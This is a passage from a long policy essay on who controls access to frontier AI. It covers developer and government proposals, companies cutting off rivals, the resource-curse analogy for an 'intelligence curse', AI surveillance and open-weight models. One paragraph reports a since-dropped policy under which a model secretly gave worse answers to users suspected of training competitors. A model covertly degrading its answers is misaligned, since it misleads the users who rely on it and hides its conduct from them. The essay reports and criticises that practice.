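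Amodei openly wants the United States to have a lead over China because he believes it would let American companies proceed more carefully without allowing authoritarian states to build the strongest AI first. He accepts a wider gap between countries for the sake of safety. A user in Kenya or Brazil who relies on a Chinese open-weight model might bear the consequences of that gap without having any say in it.

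He does try to limit the government's discretion, writing that blocking decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in Greek, adds that states could pass stricter laws and that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal.

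### What OpenAI asked for the same day

A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may become relative to people. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the proposal's two principles. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Neither principle names a body that would set the limits or punish a company for breaking them.

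OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Perplexity measures how badly text surprises a model. The model reads a passage and, before each token, estimates how likely every possible next token is. If it gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

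A model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models and promises to publish its progress on it.

Published perplexity figures would help outsiders judge how far ahead an unreleased model is. But two developers' figures are comparable only if both test on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements in how a model is used. As described earlier, better handling of stored context nearly tripled one OpenAI model's score on a reasoning test, and software around a model can produce such gains without making the model better at predicting text. OpenAI accepts that other tests would also be needed.

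Altman has warned about concentrated power many times. In *Our principles* (2026), he presented power in the hands of a few as one of two possible futures. In August he told a podcaster he feared a handful of companies or people might control AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). In September he named two ways AI could go very badly, which were power concentrating in one person or company and humans losing control of the future to AI. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also says the company wants power to be widely distributed.

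OpenAI can restrict Astra without contradicting this view if the restrictions are temporary and apply to everyone equally. A permanent arrangement in which the company picks who gets the full version would be harder to defend. The company's limits on capability might help, since followers can catch up with a leader who has to stop at a threshold. But somebody has to decide when the leader may continue, and Altman says only that "society will have to decide". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still differ on regulation.

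### When a developer refuses a competitor

Developers have also restricted access for reasons mostly unrelated to dangerous requests. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, describes a policy that allowed Anthropic to secretly make a model's answers worse when users appeared to be training competing AI systems with it. Researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic dropped the policy.

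A secret reduction in quality can do more harm than an open refusal. A customer who is refused can look for another supplier, but one who gets poor answers may spend weeks trying to fix their own software. A university team testing the model might also publish false results about what it can do. Konwinski thinks the policy mattered less than Anthropic's belief that it had the right to make such a decision.

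After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, OpenAI announced a plan to end the tool's access to its models. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, also develops AI. A change of owner doesn't make Cursor's users more likely to write computer viruses, so misuse can't be the reason. OpenAI might reasonably fear that a rival would train on its models' answers, but a power company could not cut off a factory because a competing power company had bought it.

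Whether such a refusal is profitable depends on whether the rival can get an equally good model elsewhere. Suppose a company whose coding tool has a million customers spends $5 million a month on a developer's models, from which the developer makes $2.5 million in profit. The developer also sells its own coding tool, which earns it $10 a month per user. If it cuts off the rival and nobody else has an equally good model, 300,000 users might switch to the developer's tool, and the developer would gain $3 million a month and lose $2.5 million. If the rival can find an equally good model, perhaps only 30,000 users would switch, and the developer would lose $2.5 million a month to gain $300,000.

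Competition between developers can discourage them from refusing to let rivals use their models, even when no law forbids such refusals. It works less well if all the developers sell coding tools and want the same rival to fail, or if safety rules leave only one or two of them able to sell the strongest models.

### Is safety a good reason for exclusivity?

In computer security, there is a strong case for giving a model to selected users first, but only for a limited time. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that 10,000 organisations use. The maintainers need 30 days to write a fix, and the organisations need another 30 to install it. If everybody gets the model on the same day, an attacker may find the flaw at once and have 60 days to exploit it. If the maintainers and organisations get the model 60 days early, they can write and install the fix before the attacker starts.

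After that, the head start is no longer needed for that flaw. A restriction meant to prevent biological weapons would have to last much longer, because nobody can repair the human body the way they repair software. But it protects people only while the same ability isn't available elsewhere. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months later, continuing to refuse ordinary customers does little for safety.

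A developer that wants to protect as many people as possible will choose the largest banks, cloud companies and software firms as partners, because their weaknesses affect the most people. Those firms then have better security than smaller competitors and more experience with the newest models, so a decision made only for safety can strengthen established companies.

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he objects that, in the name of safety, a handful of companies are increasingly deciding who may work at the frontier and what research they may do, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". Universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, but he says they now have almost no access to the systems built on those ideas. He compares AI to the internet, whose designers kept its basic rules open so that anyone could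 build on them without a telephone company's permission.

Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, so he wants many more researchers to examine the strongest models. Amodei uses the same two industries to argue that governments should have the power to block models. Both comparisons are fair, since investigators publish what they learn from air accidents and regulators can ground an aircraft. But correcting mistakes openly works best when people survive them, and a large biological attack could kill many people before anyone learned from it. Giving full access to vetted university researchers, but not to the whole public, could address much of Konwinski's complaint.

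Other critics suspect that safety rules would protect the companies that ask for them. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb regulatory costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. A compliance bill of $20 million a year would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that takes in $50 million. For frontier models, though, the cost of training matters far more. Konwinski puts that cost in the billions, and an investor willing to spend $2 billion on a new developer will probably not give up over another $20 million. The argument about costs is stronger against rules that also cover smaller models. Influence over the standards is the bigger worry at the frontier, because a developer could favour tests that suit its own methods.

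The Blaze also points out that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and the feared disaster did not happen. That is a good reason to demand evidence for each new warning, but a weaker reason to oppose restricting Mythos, because testers can check whether a model finds real flaws in software, whereas GPT-2's effect on public debate was a guess. The GPT-2 restriction was also temporary, since OpenAI released the full model later the same year.

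In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) criticizes who is proposing the rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition could lead to terrible results, but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei could answer that Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks with no promise that others would do the same, which a company interested only in its lead would be unlikely to do. But the delay doesn't establish his motives, since a company might accept a short delay to gain influence over a law that would last for years.

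Amodei thinks a company at the front can get others to copy its safety practices, a process he calls a "race to the top". He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can have some of the same influence. Zvi doubts this part of Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, because he thinks the company's own standards are still far too low to justify the extra speed. If Zvi is right, the safety benefits of having a careful company in front are a poor reason to accept the power that comes with its position.

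### Company or state

Developers currently have the most control over which models exist. They decide which models to train, what the models will refuse and whether anybody outside learns about them. The US government has more power to stop a model, because it can use the law against a company on its territory. But it can't block a model it doesn't know about or judge a danger its staff don't understand. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Without it, officials would formally decide but would mostly rely on advice from the firms they were meant to control.

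A government with such expertise would be dangerous in a different way. Officials could approve models from companies that supported the president and delay the others, or block a model because it gave embarrassing answers about a war. They might also keep the strongest systems for themselves, making it easier for a small group to seize power. Amodei does ask for a defined process, so Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, is too harsh in complaining that Amodei writes a great deal about making AI behave well and nothing about making regulators behave well. Still, a process restrains officials only if courts can review their reasons and officials obey the courts.

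The companies that sell the strongest models and the officials who approve them don't answer to most of the people affected. A German bank or an Indian hospital may depend on a model that an American company sells and American officials approve, but the bank's customers and the hospital's patients have no vote over either.

Congress might soon write some of these decisions into law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton reports that they are expected to be more active on AI than the Republicans have been. Cohen expects Trump to veto any regulation, so supporters would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Some Democrats want to go further than Amodei. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn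 It's Not Enough* (2026). An effective ban would stop insiders from keeping such systems for themselves, but it would not determine who could use the strongest legal models.

### A public register of access

A public register could show how large the insiders' advantage is. For each frontier model, the developer would record when training ended, when its staff began to use the model, when partners got it and when the public did. Independent testers would give the internal and public versions the same tasks and publish the difference in scores. They could also compare refusals by sending the same 200 legitimate security requests from an approved account and an ordinary one. If the approved account got help with 180 requests and the ordinary one with 60, approved users would be getting three times as much help from the same model.

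The register would also help show whether safety or commercial advantage explains a restriction. If safety is the reason, developers should relax the restriction soon after the software is repaired or an equally capable model becomes freely available. They should also accept small firms and competitors that meet the same security standard as large partners. If restrictions outlast the danger, or developers keep refusing qualified competitors, Konwinski's charge becomes much more convincing.

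A useful record of the government's role would show how often officials removed a customer whom a developer had approved, how often they admitted one whom it had rejected, and how often a developer released a model against their advice. If officials nearly always accept the developer's list, the companies are still in charge, even if the government formally approves each customer. Access is no longer voluntary in practice if developers always defer to officials, and a rejected customer should then be able to challenge the decision in court.

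## Whether governments still depend on their people

In a democracy, the officials who approve or block AI models answer to voters. People who worry about the intelligence curse think voters will lose this power once governments stop needing their taxes, work and military service. *The Intelligence Curse* argues from history that citizens could bargain because leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". Past governments have needed their people to very different degrees, so the claim can be tested.

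A ruler's need for people has not always given those people power. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century and made workers scarce. English peasants used the shortage to get higher wages and eventually their freedom. Landlords in much of eastern Europe later responded to a shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. In Kuwait and Qatar today, foreigners do most of the work and have hardly any political rights. People gain power from a ruler's need only if they can refuse, for example by leaving, striking or withholding taxes.

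### Governments that live off oil

Oil gives a government money it doesn't have to collect from its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined whether this makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of its economy. He then tested whether those exports predicted a country's score five years later, allowing for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

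Ross estimated that oil lowered a country's score by 1.5 points if the country relied on it as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its export income mostly goes to private sellers. Oil had a larger effect in poor countries. Ross estimated that a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if its average income was $8,000.

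Ross tested three explanations for oil's apparent effect on democracy. Oil money may let rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pay for soldiers and police, or make a country richer without moving people into the specialised jobs that help them organise. Countries that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces.

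The evidence on jobs is the most directly relevant to AI. Three of Ross's four measures of employment in industry and services were associated with more democracy, while school enrolment, life expectancy and city living made no clear difference. Healthy, educated people without such jobs might therefore have little political influence. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the job figures covered only about 76 countries, and Ross could not detect any effect of oil in that smaller group.

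*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) describes a field experiment on taxes and windfalls with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Villagers in the part about taxes monitored their officials more closely, while those in the part about a windfall did not.

### Comparing countries and following one country

Saudi Arabia and Portugal differ in much more than oil. If oil countries are less democratic because of their dynasties or colonial history, researchers who compare countries with one another may wrongly blame oil. One solution is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, he could no longer detect an effect of oil.

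Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a larger challenge on the same idea in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which concluded that there was no resource curse. Using data going back to 1800, they looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

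Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly studied oil countries without comparing them to others. Suppose an oil country's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 while a similar country without oil goes from 30 to 60. Oil would seem harmless to researchers who followed only the first country, even though it had fallen 20 points behind the second. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when both groups of countries became more democratic but those without oil did so faster.

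Andersen and Ross also argued that the effect of oil had changed. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate as those without it, 1.74 percent a year compared with 1.67 percent. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 1.56 percent with oil and 3.70 percent without it. At those rates, a dictatorship would have a 29 percent chance of becoming democratic over 22 years with oil and a 56 percent chance without it. Andersen and Ross also found the post-1980 effect when they controlled for lasting differences between countries.

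The two methods also cover different lengths of time. A study of changes within a country measures what happens when its oil income rises or falls, and a dictator with savings can survive a few bad years without changing how he rules. A comparison between countries mostly captures the effect of having had a lot of oil for decades. Ross concludes in his 2015 review that high oil income helps dictatorships last, while short-term increases have no consistent effect. Rulers may need years of high revenue to build the organisations that distribute favours.

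Lall, who filled gaps in the data statistically, also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations. But the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

Some of the link between oil and dictatorship may also be an illusion. *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* argues that oil affected which places on the Arabian Peninsula became countries. Suppose there are ten small monarchies, and the five with oil become independent while larger neighbours absorb the five without it. A list of countries would then include only the five with oil, so oil would appear to cause monarchy. After correcting for this, the paper finds that oil has a negligible effect on the survival of dictatorships. Brooks and Kurtz suggest in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that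 researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade earlier.

On balance, the evidence suggests that oil money helps existing dictators stay in power. The evidence is much weaker on whether oil money can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, and people in rich democracies would want to know whether AI could do that. Some studies in Ross's 2015 review find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only poor democracies or those with weak institutions. At the local level, windfalls seem to help elected politicians keep their jobs.

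The history of the 1970s also suggests that oil's effect on democracy depends on who gets the profit. Oil did little visible harm while foreign companies kept much of the money. Likewise, AI profits would free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government could capture those profits through taxes or ownership.

### What Norway had before the oil

Norway's parliament gained control over the king's ministers in 1884. All men could vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. The country found its first big oil field in 1969, so voters, parties and courts were in place before there was any oil money. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

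Norway also chose to keep depending on its taxpayers. It puts the state's oil income into a fund, spends only a small part of the fund each year and still taxes wages and sales heavily. A government that already answers to voters can limit itself in this way, whereas a dictator has little reason to. Guyana, which is much poorer and began producing oil in 2019, will be a harder test. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics, but a few years is a short time for this kind of research.

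Norway's democracy has survived a large new source of revenue, but that is less reassuring about AI than about oil. The oil industry employs few Norwegians, and the country still needs the rest to work as teachers, nurses, builders and soldiers. No established democracy has yet been able to do without most of its people's work. In Kuwait and Qatar, citizens do little of the work and governments treat them generously, but those countries weren't democracies before the oil.

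### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Rulers have also needed people to fight. *The Intelligence Curse* gives an ancient example. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots, which dominated the battlefield, could have bronze weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

Railways had a similar effect on the size of armies, according to *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage. They studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Trains made it possible to move and supply enormous armies in the nineteenth century, but accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century.

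Scheve and Stasavage argue that mass armies also led governments to tax the rich, because it seemed fair that the wealthy should pay more when the state forced ordinary men to risk their lives. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Their paper *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) compared top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000. High rates were strongly linked to mass mobilisation for war, but extending the vote seemed to make little difference. This is a reason to doubt that votes alone will make the owners of AI share their gains.

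War has often helped people win the vote too. Swedish reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote". Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, and Stalin conscripted millions without giving them any say in government. Mass armies seem to have strengthened demands for rights mainly where people could already make them.

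Many democracies have since stopped conscripting people. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result. But the top American income tax rate fell from 91 percent in the early 1960s to 37 percent now. If Scheve and Stasavage are right about why rates rose, this suggests that the vote can outlast the need for soldiers more easily than heavy taxes on the rich can. This may be partly because voters can use the vote to defend it, while a high tax rate needs a new majority whenever somebody proposes to cut it. However, these governments still needed people's work and taxes.

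### Concessions to prevent a revolution

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer a different explanation for democracy in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer people the vote to avoid a revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister who brought in Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

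Acemoglu and Robinson explain why an elite's promise to give the poor more money may not prevent a revolt unless the poor also get the vote. Suppose the poor get 20 units of income a year. A successful revolt would raise this to 40 and a failed one would reduce it to 10. If a revolt has an even chance of success, the poor would get 25 on average, so they have a reason to rebel. The elite could promise them 28. But people can rarely organise a revolt, perhaps in one year out of ten, and the elite has no reason to keep paying in the other nine. The poor would then average only 20.8, which is less than the 25 they could expect from a revolt. The vote makes the promise believable because it gives the poor power even in years when they cannot revolt.

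Automated policing could change this calculation. If it reduced a revolt's chance of success from one in two to one in ten, the revolt would be worth 13. The poor would be better off accepting their 20, and the elite would not have to offer them anything. In this example, a revolt is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above one in three. Machines that always follow orders could push the chance below that level even if people were just as angry.

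Oil states offer some evidence that rulers respond to threats. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in an essay by Luke Drago, say that rulers' spending reflects the threats they see to their own survival. Oman's sultan was fighting an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar when he began to expand public services. If he had been better able to crush the rebels, he might have spent less on winning people over.

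Elites had reasons besides fear of revolution to give people the vote. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the British elite expected to gain from reform. Politicians with small electorates could win by handing out favours, while those with large electorates had to offer services that benefited everyone, such as clean water and sewers. Automated policing would not remove this motive for reform, but full automation might weaken it because cities would no longer need healthy workers.

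### AI surveillance and protest

The best evidence on AI and unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of protests since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems reduced protest, the researchers used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Fine weather led to less protest in places that had bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less.

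They also found that the companies with these contracts went on to develop more new products, for private customers as well as for the government. Unrest created demand for surveillance, and the contracts helped to produce better technology. Surveillance could therefore keep a dictatorship in power without slowing its technical progress, which is a problem for the argument that countries need freedom in order to innovate.

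People may still have some influence over the government even if they protest less. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules, and the government dropped most of those rules the following month. It had other reasons, including the cost of the policy and the spread of the virus, but surveillance had not prevented the protests. The systems in the study also helped police recognise people but did not replace the police, who could still sympathise with a crowd. The study therefore supports the prediction that AI will make protest harder, but it can't show what would happen if machines also did the policing.

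### How much governments still need people

Today's economies are far from the condition the argument requires. The International Labour Organization estimated that workers received 52.4 percent of the world's income in 2024. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of nonfarm business output at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That is roughly ten points lower than in 2000, but most of the fall came before modern AI. At that rate, about 0.4 points a year, the share would take some 85 years to reach 20 percent, compared with 17 years at two points a year. So far there is no clear sign of the faster decline.

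Governments still depend heavily on workers for revenue. In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in nearly half of all tax revenue. Most of this money comes from work, though some income tax falls on dividends and other income from property. The share of revenue that comes from company taxes could serve as a warning sign of the intelligence curse. In the United States it was only 6.5 percent, according to Drago. By contrast, oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya.

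Ireland is a democracy that already relies heavily on company taxes. In 2023, company tax brought in €23.8 billion of its €88.1 billion in tax revenue, or 27 percent, and much of it came from a handful of American firms. Irish elections are still competitive, but Ireland is a weak test of what would happen if a government could ignore its workers, because nearly three-quarters of its tax revenue came from other taxes and the country had close to full employment.

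The clearest signs of change in employment are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The fall is serious for people starting a career, but governments still depend on the taxes that other workers pay.

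Governments also need people to carry out their decisions. They employ nearly a fifth of all workers in OECD countries, including teachers, nurses, police and soldiers. Many of these jobs involve physical work or personal contact, which AI has changed less than office work. But governments could stop needing some groups long before others. If AI replaced tax inspectors but not nurses, only a strike by nurses would still worry ministers.

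### Do pensioners disprove the argument?

Retired people do no paid work, rarely serve in the army and usually pay less tax than when they worked. Yet governments in OECD countries spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. A politician who proposes to cut pensions can expect to lose pensioners' votes, whatever they contribute to the economy. If AI put most people out of work, the unemployed would be an even larger group of voters.

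Courts and habit protect pensioners too. A pension is a legal claim, and most people think it wrong to break a promise that someone has relied on for forty years. Officials pay pensions every month without asking whether they are worth the cost. The intelligence curse works through incentives, but much of what governments do comes from rules that nobody has thought worth changing. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that institutions change slowly but expects incentives to shape what they do in the long run.

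One reply is that people won these rights when their labour mattered. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced public pensions in 1889 partly to draw industrial workers away from socialism. Workers still support pensions because they expect to retire and would otherwise have to support their parents, so pensioners have allies whom the government needs. If hardly anybody worked, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, with more votes than pensioners have now but no allies who could strike.

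It is also unclear how much voting explains pension spending. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004). After adjusting for differences such as income and the age of the population, they found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions than nondemocracies. Some dictatorships clearly had reasons other than votes to pay pensions. This weakens both the pensioners' example as evidence for the power of the vote and the idea that governments support only people who are useful to them or can remove them from power.

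A right can outlast the conditions that produced it, as the vote outlived conscription in Britain and the United States. But a right can also fail while it is still written in law. After the American Civil War, a constitutional amendment barred states from denying men the vote because of their race. Louisiana then introduced rules that cut the number of registered Black voters from more than 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. This happened even though landowners still depended on Black workers and the amendment was still in force, because the federal government had stopped enforcing the law and local officials used violence and fraud against people who resisted.

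That history is a problem for both sides, because neither economic need nor the law protected these voters. Losing economic power may therefore matter less than the intelligence curse argument implies, but citizens who lost it would still need somebody able and willing to enforce their rights. The pensioners' example is most convincing in a country where elections can remove the government, judges can make it obey and the police accept both. It is little comfort to people in a dictatorship, who would lose one of the few kinds of power they have.

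### Places to watch

Researchers can learn more before full automation, because some towns and counties already get a large part of their revenue from data centres. They could compare each with a similar place that has none, as Andersen and Ross compared countries with and without oil. Suppose both kinds of town spend 40 percent of their budgets on schools, and ten years later the share is 30 percent in the data-centre towns and still 40 percent in the others. That would be consistent with the intelligence curse, unless the richer towns were spending more in total and already had good schools. Comparing spending per pupil would help to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could also record whether residents attended fewer council meetings or asked fewer questions about the budget, as one would expect from the Indonesian experiment.

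Counting concessions as well as protests would help show whether AI surveillance weakens people's power over their governments. If protesters in cities with more AI surveillance win their demands as often as protesters elsewhere, governments there still fear or respect public opinion. If protests become both rarer and less successful, people have lost power.

The most important test will come if labour's share of income falls sharply in an established democracy, for example from 55 to 40 percent within ten years. Governments would then have less financial reason to spend on people of working age, though those people would have as many votes as before. If spending on their health, training and income held up, and elections could still change it, that would show that voting can protect people even when governments have little economic need for them. If governments cut that spending despite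 voters' opposition, or made voting harder for people without work, Drago and Laine would have much better evidence for their argument than oil-rich states can provide.

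## Proposals for spreading control, and what each assumes

If voters lose influence once governments stop needing their work, their best chance to change the outcome is before then. Some proposals would give people the models or regulate the companies that supply them. Others would share out the income from AI or the machines that produce it, or limit what anyone can use AI to do. Each needs somebody powerful to adopt it, and several would merely move power from companies to a government.

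### Publishing the models

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up its file, can no longer refuse a customer, raise the price or secretly make the answers worse. Open weights address the worry that a few companies will decide who may use strong AI. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models also help prevent governments from interfering with access to information. A government can order one company to close an account, but it can't easily recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

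Open weights help a worker much less if her employer no longer needs her, because the employer can download the free model too. A fund with ten times as many chips as its rival can also run ten times as many copies of the model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of large companies profiting from free software. Amazon built its own database service on MongoDB, an open-source database. Google's Android is open source, but phone buyers have only two realistic choices of operating system.

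A free model is also a good substitute only while it stays close to the frontier, and the closest free models come from China. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft covers models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (weights), or rank among the world's top ten.

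Developers would still not need a licence to let foreigners use such models through websites and apps. The controls would apply to handing over the file, which makes a user independent of the supplier. However, the rules are not final, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the ministries also suggested automatic licences for open-source releases. Exporters already have to register, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so for open releases. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is letting the models out while making clear that it could stop them. If it did, users elsewhere would keep the files they have, but these would become outdated.

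The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain to create an American supply of open-weight models. Leading developers want an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Any company with servers could then host the models, and competition between hosts would push the price towards the cost of computing. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developers' trade secrets. The Institute thinks some, though perhaps not many, could meet all these conditions. Congress would have to pass the exemption. Companies that cooperate on security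 might also find it easier to agree on whom to keep out.

The main argument against open weights is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Some developers are trying to publish models without the most dangerous abilities. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released GLM-5.3. Removing these abilities may preserve most of the benefit of open models, since a shopkeeper doesn't need a model that can break into a bank's systems. But defenders also need to find flaws to repair them, so small firms that rely on open models may end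 up less secure than large firms with access to the restricted ones.

### Rules for the companies that supply AI

Narechania and Sitaraman would borrow rules from railways, telephones and electricity. The strictest, structural separation, bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 the Hepburn Act stopped American railways from carrying goods produced by companies they had a stake in, because a railway could favour those goods over a competitor's. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that rents out cloud computing could not also develop models, so Google would have to split in two. Regulators could enforce this fairly easily, because they would only need to know which businesses a company was in.

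A non-discrimination rule would let Google keep both businesses but make it treat rival developers as it treats its own. Suppliers would publish their prices and accept all customers, with limited exceptions. The same rule for models could have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Cursor because of who had bought it. A non-discrimination rule would be harder to enforce, since regulators would have to rely partly on complaints from firms that depend on the supplier. A duty to serve everyone would also conflict with keeping dangerous models from criminals. Regulators could reduce that conflict by publishing security requirements and making the developer accept any customer who met them.

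Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers take their numbers to a competitor. A common technical interface for AI would let a business switch models without rewriting its software.

Narechania and Sitaraman want these rules set in advance because antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. American courts have also made such cases hard to win. When rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale.

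Regulators could also limit prices, which helps more when a monopoly is keeping the price high than when chips are scarce. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that customers buy 100 fewer units of AI work a day for every dollar added to the price, and that the full cost of supply, including chips, is $12 a unit. A monopolist that charges $51 sells 4,900 units a day. If a regulator lowers the price to $12, customers buy 8,800, and many people who could not afford AI now can. But if the world has only enough chips for 4,000 units a day, customers will want 8,800 at that price, and the limit gives power to whoever decides which of them go without.

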